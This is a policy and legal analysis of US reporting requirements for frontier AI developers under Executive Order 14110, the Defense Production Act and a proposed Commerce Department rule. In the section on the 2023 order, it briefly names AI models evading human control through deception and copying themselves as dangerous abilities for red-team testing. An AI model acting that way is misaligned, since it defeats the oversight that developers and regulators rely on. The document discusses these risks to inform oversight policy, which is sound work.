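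Companies have also asked for limits on how the government may use their answers. In comments on the 2024 rule, OpenAI asked BIS to use the information only to ensure the availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", Bullock reported, and Anthropic asked for secure handling. Census law, the strictest existing model, allows the government to use answers only for statistics. An AI overseer couldn't work under that rule, because it may need to act on a single company's answer. A narrower ban on using reports in export cases, with an exception for serious crimes, would encourage candor but would let some violations go unpunished. Companies would have more reason to trust such a ban if Congress wrote it into law, since a later administration can withdraw an agency's promise.

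The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation includes confidential filing in its plan for reports on automated AI research. Confidential filing keeps answers from rivals and the public, but it does not by itself separate the officials who collect the answers from those who enforce other rules. The government could do that by having a different agency collect and hold the answers. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have voluntarily reported safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before the Federal Aviation Administration sees the reports. This encourages people to admit mistakes, but the regulator can't easily go back to a pilot with questions. There are so few frontier AI developers that removing a company's name would often fail to hide its identity, and the separate agency would also need its own AI experts.

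Officials could instead read the most sensitive records at the company's offices. Section 705 already allows such inspections, and a company need not supply copies of its records if it formally agrees with the government on what they contain. Under such an agreement, BIS could record its conclusions without collecting secrets that hackers could steal. But officials would find it harder to compare companies or check an old answer against a new one, and the company would see which documents interested them.

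This drawback seems acceptable for detailed descriptions of how a developer protects its model weights, which officials may need to study only occasionally. It is harder to justify for the size and date of the next training run. Those details take up a few lines, and officials would need them at hand to compare developers and prepare for new models.

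## The 2023 executive order and the proposed quarterly reports for AI developers

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), a broad order on AI policy. Section 4.2 invoked the Defense Production Act and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. The reports were to cover most of the facts an AI overseer would want, including companies' plans for their next training runs.

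The duty applied to any company building a potential "dual-use foundation model", or "demonstrating an intent" to build one. The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on broad data and useful for many purposes. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

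These companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" about their current and planned training, who owned and held their model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report red-team results and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a company could have limited what it had to report by doing little testing.

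Cluster owners, who could be individuals as well as companies, had to report only a cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The order also set reporting thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

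A cluster needs 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, to reach 10^20. A developer that crossed 10^26 operations with 30,000 such chips, as in the earlier example, would have to report on its model but not on its cluster. A cloud company with 100,000 chips would have to report its cluster even if it never trained a model.

### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. BIS's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a pilot. Neither the press release nor the rule BIS proposed that September gave the number of recipients.

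The proposal estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, but that is not the number BIS surveyed. The range is surprisingly wide, given that BIS had questioned the most likely companies eight months earlier. BIS may have kept it vague on purpose, because an exact count of so few companies could have revealed something about their answers.

A comment from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group with nearly 400 members, gives some idea of the questions. The survey collected scores on standard benchmarks and asked how companies evaluated their models for dangerous abilities. It also seems to have asked when a company would "pause" development or deployment, and how outside evaluators influenced its decisions. SIIA objected that companies more often consider whether they have the right safeguards than whether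 to pause, and that outside evaluators usually can't judge whether a model is fit for release. These are reasonable points about wording, and they also suggest that BIS went well beyond the usual survey topics of supply chains and finances to ask how companies decide what is safe.

On the day BIS sent the survey, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to report whenever they trained a new large language model, and share their safety data "so we can review it". She did not say what the government might do with the information, according to *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser, was more specific about the survey's purpose, telling Boak (*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024) that the government wanted to know AI systems were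 safe before their release. But companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so BIS would have had trouble comparing developers' red-team results.

The survey was also proposed early. BIS acknowledged in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so most of what companies could report about models above it would have been plans.

Officials have published very little about companies' answers. *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (Commerce Department, October 2024) stated that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, but it gave no totals or findings.

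### From one survey to quarterly reports

BIS published its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024. The rule would have added a section to BIS's survey regulations, turning the one-time survey into a quarterly one. Under the existing regulations, a company responds only after BIS writes to it, but the proposal would have required any company above the thresholds to report without being asked. Companies that had completed the January survey would have had to report only additions and changes.

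The proposal kept the order's main numbers but altered some of the conditions around them.

| Condition | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
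| Cluster's network links | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | One data center | No condition |

The faster network speed would have excluded some clusters whose chips exchange data too slowly for the largest training runs. Dropping the location condition would have included others, because a company could no longer avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several linked sites. The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations. Owners would have had to calculate a cluster's speed without "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping calculations that involve zeros.

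The switch from models to training runs could have created a loophole. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 5 × 10^25 to improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the order's threshold, but neither stage exceeds it alone. BIS defined training broadly enough to include both stages, but did not say whether a company had to add them together. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) complained that the definition was unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that did not count as training.

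BIS defined a "covered U.S. person" to include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they lived, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under American law, along with its foreign branches. Universities and research centers counted as companies. A foreign developer's American subsidiary would have had to report its own activities, but a foreign developer with no American entity or staff would not have had to report.

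A company's first notification could be short, since it only had to identify its planned runs and clusters. BIS would then send questions, which had to address four topics:

- current and planned training, and its protection against sophisticated threats
- ownership, possession and protection of model weights
- red-team results and what the company did about them
- other information about safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

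The proposal attributed all four topics to the executive order, but section 4.2 of the order contains only the first three. The fourth would have let BIS ask about nearly anything related to safety, and BIS could also have asked about matters outside the four topics. The fourth could have covered automated AI research, for example, which the proposal did not mention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked BIS to include it. MIRI also noted that no topic explicitly covered computing clusters, although owning one could trigger the duty to report. It suggested asking about each cluster's chips, customers and emergency shutdown procedures, citing a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours.

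### One training run under the proposed rule

The table shows a hypothetical schedule for 2025, as if the rule had been in force and the developer with 30,000 chips had decided in February to start its 96-day run on June 2. The rule fixed the notification dates and the company's deadlines but set no deadlines for BIS. In the table, BIS is assumed to take about a week to respond each time and to find some of the first answers incomplete.

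| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | The company emails BIS to identify every large run or new cluster it plans before October 15, including this run |
| April 22 | BIS sends its questions |
| May 22 | Answers are due, after 30 days |
| May 29 | BIS tells the company that some answers are incomplete |
| June 2 | Training begins |
| June 12 | Revised answers are due, after 14 days |
| June 20 | BIS asks the company to clarify two answers |
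| June 27 | Clarifications are due, after 7 days |
| July 15 | The company sends its second notification, covering plans up to January 15, 2026 |
| September 5 | Training ends |
| October 15 | The company sends its third notification, which includes the run it has finished |
| January 15, 2026, to July 15, 2027 | If it has nothing more to report, the company confirms this in seven quarterly emails |

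BIS would have learned of this run 48 days before it began and received the first full set of answers 11 days before. That is enough time to alert testers or offer help with security. A company that planned further ahead could have given up to six months' notice.

A late decision could have left BIS with no advance notice of a training run. If a developer with 100,000 chips decided on April 16 to start a 29-day run on April 20, it would have finished on May 18 and not had to tell BIS until July 15. Few companies could prepare a run of that size in four days, but one that wanted to keep its plans quiet could have delayed the formal decision until just after a filing date. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open-source AI, asked when an idea becomes a plan (Mozilla, 2024), and the proposal did not define that point. BIS could have tied the reporting duty to a visible commitment,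 such as approving a budget or reserving the chips.

Red-team results could also have arrived too late for the purpose Buchanan gave. If the company in the table tested its finished model in September and released it on October 1, its next notification would have been due on October 15. If BIS again took a week to send questions, the test results would have been due on November 21. BIS could have asked about early tests in July, but the proposal did not require companies to report results before releasing a model.

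### The defense case for asking about safety

Buchanan had described the reports as a way to protect the public from unsafe AI, but in the proposed rule BIS justified every question by the needs of the defense industry. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, observed that BIS may have emphasized defense because its survey authority comes from the DPA. Republicans in Congress had been questioning this use of the act since December 2023, as Axios reported in *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

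| Information BIS wanted | Its defense reason |
|---|---|
| Which companies are training large models or have the hardware to do so | To decide whether the government should stimulate development or support particular kinds of model |
| How companies train models to respond to different inputs, and how they test reliability | To prevent accidents in military equipment, where a failure could kill someone |
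| How companies protect models from cyberattack | To decide which models are secure enough for defense products |
| Whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, influence events, or copy themselves | To prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use such models, and decide whether to invest in countermeasures |

The first three reasons are ones a customer would have. A military that plans to put a company's model into aircraft or signals equipment would ordinarily want to know whether the model will be available, reliable and hard to sabotage. BIS's need for the information is also clear, because a defense manufacturer could not find out how every developer trains and protects its models.

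The reason for collecting results on dangerous abilities is less direct. BIS treated the model as a possible weapon for others to use, and it mentioned decisions about investment in safe AI systems, countermeasures and safeguards against theft or misuse. A red-team result could plausibly inform such an investment. But the more urgent decision would often be whether to warn a utility or press the developer for better safeguards, and quarterly reports justified by long-term industrial planning were a slow way to get the facts needed for that.

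### What commenters wanted changed

BIS gave the public 30 days to comment. Trade groups, research organizations and advocates proposed detailed changes, and often wanted opposite things.

The trade groups objected mainly to filing every quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted two a year, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. All three said the work would take longer than BIS had estimated. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the quarterly schedule and called the cost minimal compared with that of developing a large model. MIRI argued that the interval should match the length of a typical large training run and shorten if progress sped up.

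MIRI's test is sensible, and it supports the quarterly schedule because a 96-day run lasts about a quarter. An annual report with the same six-month look-ahead would give no advance notice of runs planned for the other half of the year. The trade groups had a stronger case about unchanged information. The Chamber asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, and CCIA proposed a brief statement that the cluster was still operating. BIS had promised in its explanation of the rule that companies with no changes could send a simple notification, but it left this out of the regulation itself, where one added sentence could have met the objection.

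Several safety groups thought quarterly reports would miss important events. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended extra reports on sudden breakthroughs. MIRI wanted companies to report an unplanned run above the threshold within about a week, partly to stop them from starting risky runs just after filing. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, proposed the same deadline for unexpected dangerous abilities. Palisade Research's *Response to DoC proposed AI reporting* recommended a five-day limit for reporting major improvements with immediate implications for defense.

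Of these, MIRI's proposal would have been the easiest to enforce, because a company can calculate the size of a run. A company must use its own judgment to decide whether an ability is unexpected or an improvement is major, so one that preferred not to report could usually find a reason not to.

Commenters also disagreed about using computation to decide who must report. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued for thresholds based on performance, since a smaller but better model can be more dangerous than a large one. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, also in the Commerce Department, already recommended judging risk by a model's capabilities. MIRI agreed that computation was an imperfect measure. It estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that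 rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2024 using an eighth as much computation two years later. MIRI, like the Center for AI Policy, still supported the threshold for lack of a better one.

A performance threshold could not have replaced the look-ahead, because a company can't measure the performance of a model it hasn't trained yet. It could have been a second trigger for finished models, so that companies also had to report small but capable ones. Mozilla and MIRI both asked BIS to update the compute threshold regularly. Mozilla wanted to keep smaller developers exempt as computing grew cheaper, while MIRI expected that the threshold might have to fall for the rule to keep covering dangerous models.

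Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, in which volunteers in several countries may work on a model that nobody clearly owns. Mozilla asked what an American who contributed to such a project in their free time would have to report. BIS replied, in effect, that only well-resourced technology companies could afford to cross the thresholds. That is probably true of volunteer projects, but the definition of a covered person included individuals, and BIS could have excluded unpaid contributors who had no control over a training run. For companies that release their model weights publicly, questions about how they guard those weights would make sense only before the release.

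Opinions also differed on how much BIS should collect. SIIA warned that BIS could receive more information than it could use, and asked it to collect only facts essential to national security. Chaudhry wanted BIS to receive the raw data from red-team tests, including unusual results and anonymous profiles of the testers. He argued that companies tend to report averages, while a single unusual result may reveal a model's most dangerous ability. He also doubted that a test by people with no expertise in biology could show that a model was safe in that field.

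Chaudhry was right that averages can mislead, but raw data would have been a lot of work for BIS to analyze and dangerous to store. As a simpler alternative, he suggested that companies that could not share the data report the range and distribution of results. Palisade wanted companies to add a short summary for officials without technical training. Together, the two proposals would have addressed much of SIIA's concern without hiding the worst results.

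The proposal relied heavily on companies to report honestly. Chaudhry, Palisade and IAPS all wanted a way for employees to contact BIS directly, and Palisade proposed that BIS also interview employees every quarter, choosing them from a company roster. Chaudhry suggested a registry of advanced chips, with reports from chipmakers and data centers that BIS could compare with what developers told it. The registry would help BIS find undeclared training runs but would reveal little about red-team results, which BIS would have to check through employees or inspections. The trade groups did not address these ideas in their comments, but they would probably have opposed them, since they were already asking BIS to collect less.

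Commenters on both sides agreed that BIS should not collect these answers by ordinary email. SIIA pointed out that an intruder in an official's inbox could find both an encrypted file and the separate message with its password. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also made suggestions about storage in its *Response to Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting requirements* (2024).

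### The order's revocation and the fate of the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). BIS had not issued a final rule, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report. BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal since then. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. Without such a law, a new president could end the program without Congress.

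The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but BIS's power to survey companies comes from the DPA and an older executive order, both of which remained in force. BIS could therefore have sent AI developers another survey the next day. Reviving the quarterly reports would take more work, because BIS based much of the proposal, including its definition of a dual-use foundation model, on the revoked order.

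Three days after the revocation, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. He built on it in December 2025 with another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In its comments on the administration's AI action plan, METR recommended preparing to require reports on training runs and deployments above some scale. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President relied on voluntary cooperation when he returned to government oversight of frontier models in 2026.

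Officials publicly linked only one decision to the 2024 survey, the proposal to collect more information. BIS may have used the answers to choose the new conditions for clusters, but it did not say so. The Commerce Department announcement that mentioned the survey responses also reported that the AI Safety Institute had tested a new model before its release. But the institute was testing models under agreements it had signed with two developers, not under the DPA.

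Officials may have acted on some answers without announcing it. The order was revoked less than a year after they sent the survey, and few if any of the models in use during that time exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. The survey was therefore a poor test of what the government could learn from regular reports once many models exceeded it.

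## The legal dispute over using the Defense Production Act for AI

No court has ruled on whether section 705 lets the government ask AI developers about the dangers of their models. President Trump revoked the 2023 order before anyone brought a case. The revocation left the statute in place, so the dispute could return if BIS surveys these companies again.

### The argument that section 705 covers AI developers

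Supporters rely mainly on the broad wording of section 705, which lets the President demand whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that nothing in the act limits surveys to one occasion or the act itself to defense production. Bullock quotes a 2021 paper by the former federal judge Jamie Baker, who found section 705 "clearly written" but expected its use on AI companies to bring "challenge and controversy".

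Congress has already answered one old objection to collecting industrial data under section 705 of the DPA in peacetime. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he complained that this would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. In 2003, Congress wrote industry studies into the section, and President George W. Bush signed the law. The same law added the protection of critical infrastructure to the definition of national defense. That addition may be the best textual argument for collecting red-team results, since a model that can write a working attack on a water utility is clearly relevant to protecting infrastructure.

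BIS can also point to decades of surveys, including a 1994 assessment of the AI industry that Bullock notes. That assessment makes it harder to argue that AI is a new subject for section 705, but it is weaker support for questions about dangerous abilities, which few people were testing for at the time.

Some of Bullock's other precedents are less helpful. Presidents used the DPA to keep natural gas flowing to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis, and to stop Chinese companies from buying stakes in American chip companies. The gas orders secured supply, which even critics accept as a purpose of the act. The power to block acquisitions comes from a separate section with its own detailed conditions. Neither example shows that section 705 extends to the safety of a commercial product.

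### The argument that it does not

The libertarian group Americans for Prosperity Foundation told BIS in 2024 that the DPA is an emergency law, and that outside emergencies the government should not use it for purposes not directly related to defense production. The point about emergencies is weak, because section 705 does not require an emergency and BIS has run surveys in peacetime since the 1980s.

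The objection about purpose is stronger. The information must help the government administer the DPA, which mostly gives the President ways to secure supplies and contains no power to set safety standards for products sold to the public. Critics can therefore argue that asking whether a chatbot is safe doesn't help administer any part of the act. They see safety reporting as indirect regulation, because a company that must report its tests to the government will feel pressure to run more of them and to fix the problems they reveal.

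BIS tried to meet this objection in 2024 by giving a defense reason for every question. A challenger could still argue that those reasons were a pretext, citing Ben Buchanan's earlier remark about checking that AI systems were safe. The Commerce Department lost on this ground in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), when the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the department's stated reason for asking it appeared contrived.

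In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) also objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets both parties subsidize favored industries. Grabow is writing about subsidies, but a definition this broad could also hurt BIS in court. If almost any question about a major technology concerns national defense, section 705 barely limits what BIS can ask, and judges are usually reluctant to read a statute in a way that leaves its limits with so little effect.

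A court could uphold some questions in a survey and reject others. Questions about chips and computing clusters are the safest legally because they cover productive capacity, the traditional subject of these surveys. Questions about automated AI research may be safer than they look, since an industry's capabilities include how fast it can improve its products. Requests for red-team results are harder to justify and depend on the link to infrastructure or to military use of the models. The January 2024 survey apparently also included a question about when a company would pause development. That question is the weakest, because it is hard to name a decision under the DPA that depends on the answer.

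### Major questions and the end of deference

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The Court is especially suspicious when an agency claims to find a large new power in an old law.

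Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that because of the doctrine and other rules of administrative law, agencies will need new legislation from Congress before they can restrict dangerous AI. They examine a licensing system, in which companies need approval to train or release models, and the classification of AI research as secret. Both policies would let the government stop companies from doing certain things, whereas the 2024 proposal would have required at most about 15 companies to answer questions. It is therefore much harder to describe the proposal as a power of vast economic significance.

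A challenger could reply that the doctrine also covers political significance, and few subjects in Washington are now more contested than AI. BIS would answer that it has used section 705 to question whole industries for decades. The case would be closer if BIS attached consequences to the answers. If it held up a release until a company had answered fully, for example, the survey would start to work like a license, and Mark and Scher's conclusion would apply.

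The DPA's connection to defense might not exempt it from the major questions doctrine. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the doctrine, even though that act concerns foreign threats and national emergencies.

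BIS also lost an advantage in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For the previous 40 years, they had accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. But the Court added that Congress can still give an agency discretion in the text of a law, for example by using the word "appropriate". Section 705 contains that word, followed by "in his discretion". A judge would probably decide independently what counts as administering the DPA, and then give the President considerable freedom to choose which information is useful for it.

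An older case, *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), also favors the government. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring companies to file reports with the Federal Trade Commission, asking only whether the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was definite enough, and the information was reasonably relevant. An AI developer would be very unlikely to win on the last two points, so most of the argument would be about authority.

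BIS would probably win a case about a one-time survey of computing capacity and security. The outcome is less certain for a permanent system of safety reports. Section 705 supports such a system by expressly mentioning reports and record-keeping, but BIS could not rely as heavily on past practice.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Mark and Scher mainly analyze restrictions, arguing that classifying AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A survey does not restrict what developers publish, so a challenger would have to argue that its questions compel speech.

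Companies routinely give the government facts about their business in tax returns and securities filings, and courts rarely see a constitutional problem. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court stressed that the commission was the only audience. BIS could make the same argument about confidential survey answers.

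Requiring companies to give opinions is harder to defend legally. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a California law that made online businesses assess whether their products could expose children to harmful material and give those assessments to the state on request. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject and to act against lawful speech.

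An AI developer could argue that a question about how dangerous its model is resembles the California assessments. The comparison is imperfect, since a model's ability to attack a control system is easier to measure than harm to a child from reading something online. BIS could reduce the legal risk by asking for facts, such as how many attempts succeeded and what safeguards were in place, and leaving officials to judge the danger. Factual answers would also be easier to compare.

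### Why no one sued

To sue in federal court, a person or company must show a concrete injury caused by the government. Americans for Prosperity Foundation could object to the 2024 proposal, but it had no model or cluster to report. Republican members of Congress who opposed the policy would have had the same problem. The likely plaintiffs were the companies that received the January 2024 survey, or a trade group that included one of them. BIS never finalized the quarterly rule, so that survey was the only demand they could have challenged.

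The leading developers showed little interest in doing so. Bullock reports that Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither opposed compulsory reporting in principle, and both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

The companies also had practical reasons to comply. Answering a survey costs far less than a lawsuit, and a company that went to court to avoid disclosing its safety tests would raise suspicion about the results. The lack of a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the survey was lawful.

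### Four expiration dates in 15 months

The DPA has been expired or close to expiring for most of the time since the 2023 order ended. The Congressional Research Service traces the renewals up to February 2026, and its *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) gives the date the President signed the law that ended the 2025 lapse.

| Law | Signed | Expiration date it set |
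|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization for fiscal 2019 | August 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization for fiscal 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The last date comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft. The Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, GovCon Wire reported. President Trump used the DPA in October to support oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*), so the final version very likely kept the clause on the act.

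The Defense Production Act lapsed for six weeks in 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm note, explains that agencies could not give priority to new contracts during the lapse, but companies still had to carry out their existing priority contracts. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million priority contracts and orders between fiscal 2018 and 2024, so Congress has a strong reason to keep renewing the act, whatever it thinks about AI surveys.

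A lapse could still disrupt regular reporting. If BIS's quarterly rule had been in force in 2025, companies' reports would have been due on October 15, two weeks after the DPA expired. A developer planning a large training run could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

Whether that argument would succeed depends on a conflict between two sections of the Act. Section 705 provides two extra years of authority, but section 717, the sunset provision, does not exempt section 705 from expiring. A company would say that Congress knew how to exempt a section and chose not to exempt this one. The government would reply that the two extra years would be meaningless if section 705 expired along with everything else.

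One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the two years as time to finish existing work, such as checking whether companies obeyed earlier orders. On that reading, BIS could probably collect overdue answers to a survey it sent before a lapse, but would find it harder to start a new one. The manufacturers in the 3D-printing survey could be the first to test this, if their answers are due after December 11 and Congress has not renewed the act.

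Companies that answer keep one protection during a lapse, because section 707 does not expire. It shields anyone who complies with a DPA order from liability for doing so. If a cloud provider sued an AI developer for revealing confidential contract terms to BIS, the developer could use section 707 as a defense. That defense would be less certain if BIS had sent the survey during the lapse, because the order itself might be invalid.

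Congress was considering two bills on December 8, 2026, three days before the next expiration date. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense authorization for fiscal 2027 that day. None of the nine divisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is named for the DPA, but the bill could still renew it in a single section, as a defense law did in 2018. The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend stopgap funding to March 19, 2027, but extending an agency's funding does not by itself extend the DPA.

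### What H.R. 7688 would change

The House Financial Services Committee's bill would renew the DPA and rewrite parts of section 705. In June, its sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson, tried to attach it to the defense authorization through an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026). The table compares current law with the version of the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that the Financial Services Committee approved in April.

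| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Information the President may demand | "Necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act | "Necessary" to administer the act |
| Information for industry studies | Information "in order to perform" a study | Information "essential to perform" a study |
| Maximum fine for refusing to answer | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximum fine for leaking answers | $10,000 | $100,000 |
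| Sensitive personal data | No specific limit | The President may not use section 705 to obtain it |
| Lawsuits against actions under the act | No single court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

The smallest edit may matter most because, by deleting "or appropriate, in his discretion", Congress would remove the words that best protect the President's choices after *Loper Bright*. A judge could then ask whether BIS needed each answer. Changing the standard for industry studies to "essential" would have a similar effect. BIS could probably still defend questions about clusters, but it would find open-ended questions about safety harder to defend.

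The bill would also add preparing for and responding to public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would strengthen BIS's case for asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The higher fine for refusing to answer would still be trivial for a large AI developer, but the same increase in the fine for leaks would protect trade secrets somewhat better.

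The bill's limit on personal data could cause problems for BIS. The bill defines sensitive data to include identifying information whose disclosure could cause an individual substantial "harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness". BIS could still ask how many people can access a developer's model weights, but a company might refuse to name them. The limit could also complicate Palisade Research's proposal that BIS choose employees to interview from a company roster.

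Sending every challenge to the D.C. Circuit would produce a single answer for the whole country. It would also favor the government on compelled speech, because that court decided *Full Value Advisors*. The California developers would otherwise probably sue in the Ninth Circuit, which decided *NetChoice*. The clause covers only lawsuits that challenge government action, so a company that ignored a subpoena could presumably still raise its objections in the district court where the government tried to enforce it.

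H.R. 7688 would also apply more of the ordinary federal rulemaking law to DPA regulations and require new regulations within 360 days. It would not settle whether section 705 stays in force after a lapse, because it leaves both conflicting provisions in place.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Department of War demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. He threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the two threats together treated Claude as both essential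 to national security and a danger.

Anthropic did not give in, and Hegseth chose the supply-chain label. The company sued in March. The department did not carry out its threat to use the DPA, so no court had to decide whether the act would have allowed that use.

An order of that kind would probably have relied on Title I, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. It is doubtful that this power includes making a company remove restrictions from its product. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can generally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were terms of sale and that it did not supply a version of Claude without them. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract.

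The threat does not change the legal meaning of section 705, and the power to ask questions is much milder than the power to requisition a product. But the two powers are connected, because section 705 exists to help the government administer the rest of the act. If a developer told BIS that an unreleased model was unusually good at cyberattacks, the Pentagon could use that answer to decide what to demand under Title I. A developer that had watched the dispute with Anthropic would have good reason to answer as narrowly as its lawyers allowed.

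The dispute also weakens Bullock's 2024 prediction that AI companies were unlikely to challenge reporting requirements in court. That prediction made sense when the companies and the government broadly agreed on what the information was for. Anthropic has since sued the government over a national security decision, and other developers may be less willing to assume that officials want their answers only for oversight.

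Supporters of surveys can fairly reply that the Pentagon already knows a lot about the models it buys, so a company would gain little by hiding their abilities from BIS. This is less true of unreleased models, which overseers most need to ask about. Congress could address the problem by barring the government from using a company's survey answers to prepare Title I orders against it. H.R. 7688's changes to section 705 include no such limit.

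## The proposed rule on foreign customers of cloud computing

A foreign company can train a frontier model on computers rented from an American cloud provider. On January 29, 2024, three days after it surveyed AI developers, BIS proposed a rule that would have required providers to report such customers. BIS based the rule on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the President power over dealings with foreigners, rather than on the DPA.

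### What IEEPA allows

The President can use the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (govinfo, 2024) only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and the President may use the powers only to deal with it. IEEPA does not expire, unlike most of the DPA, but each emergency ends after a year unless the President continues it.

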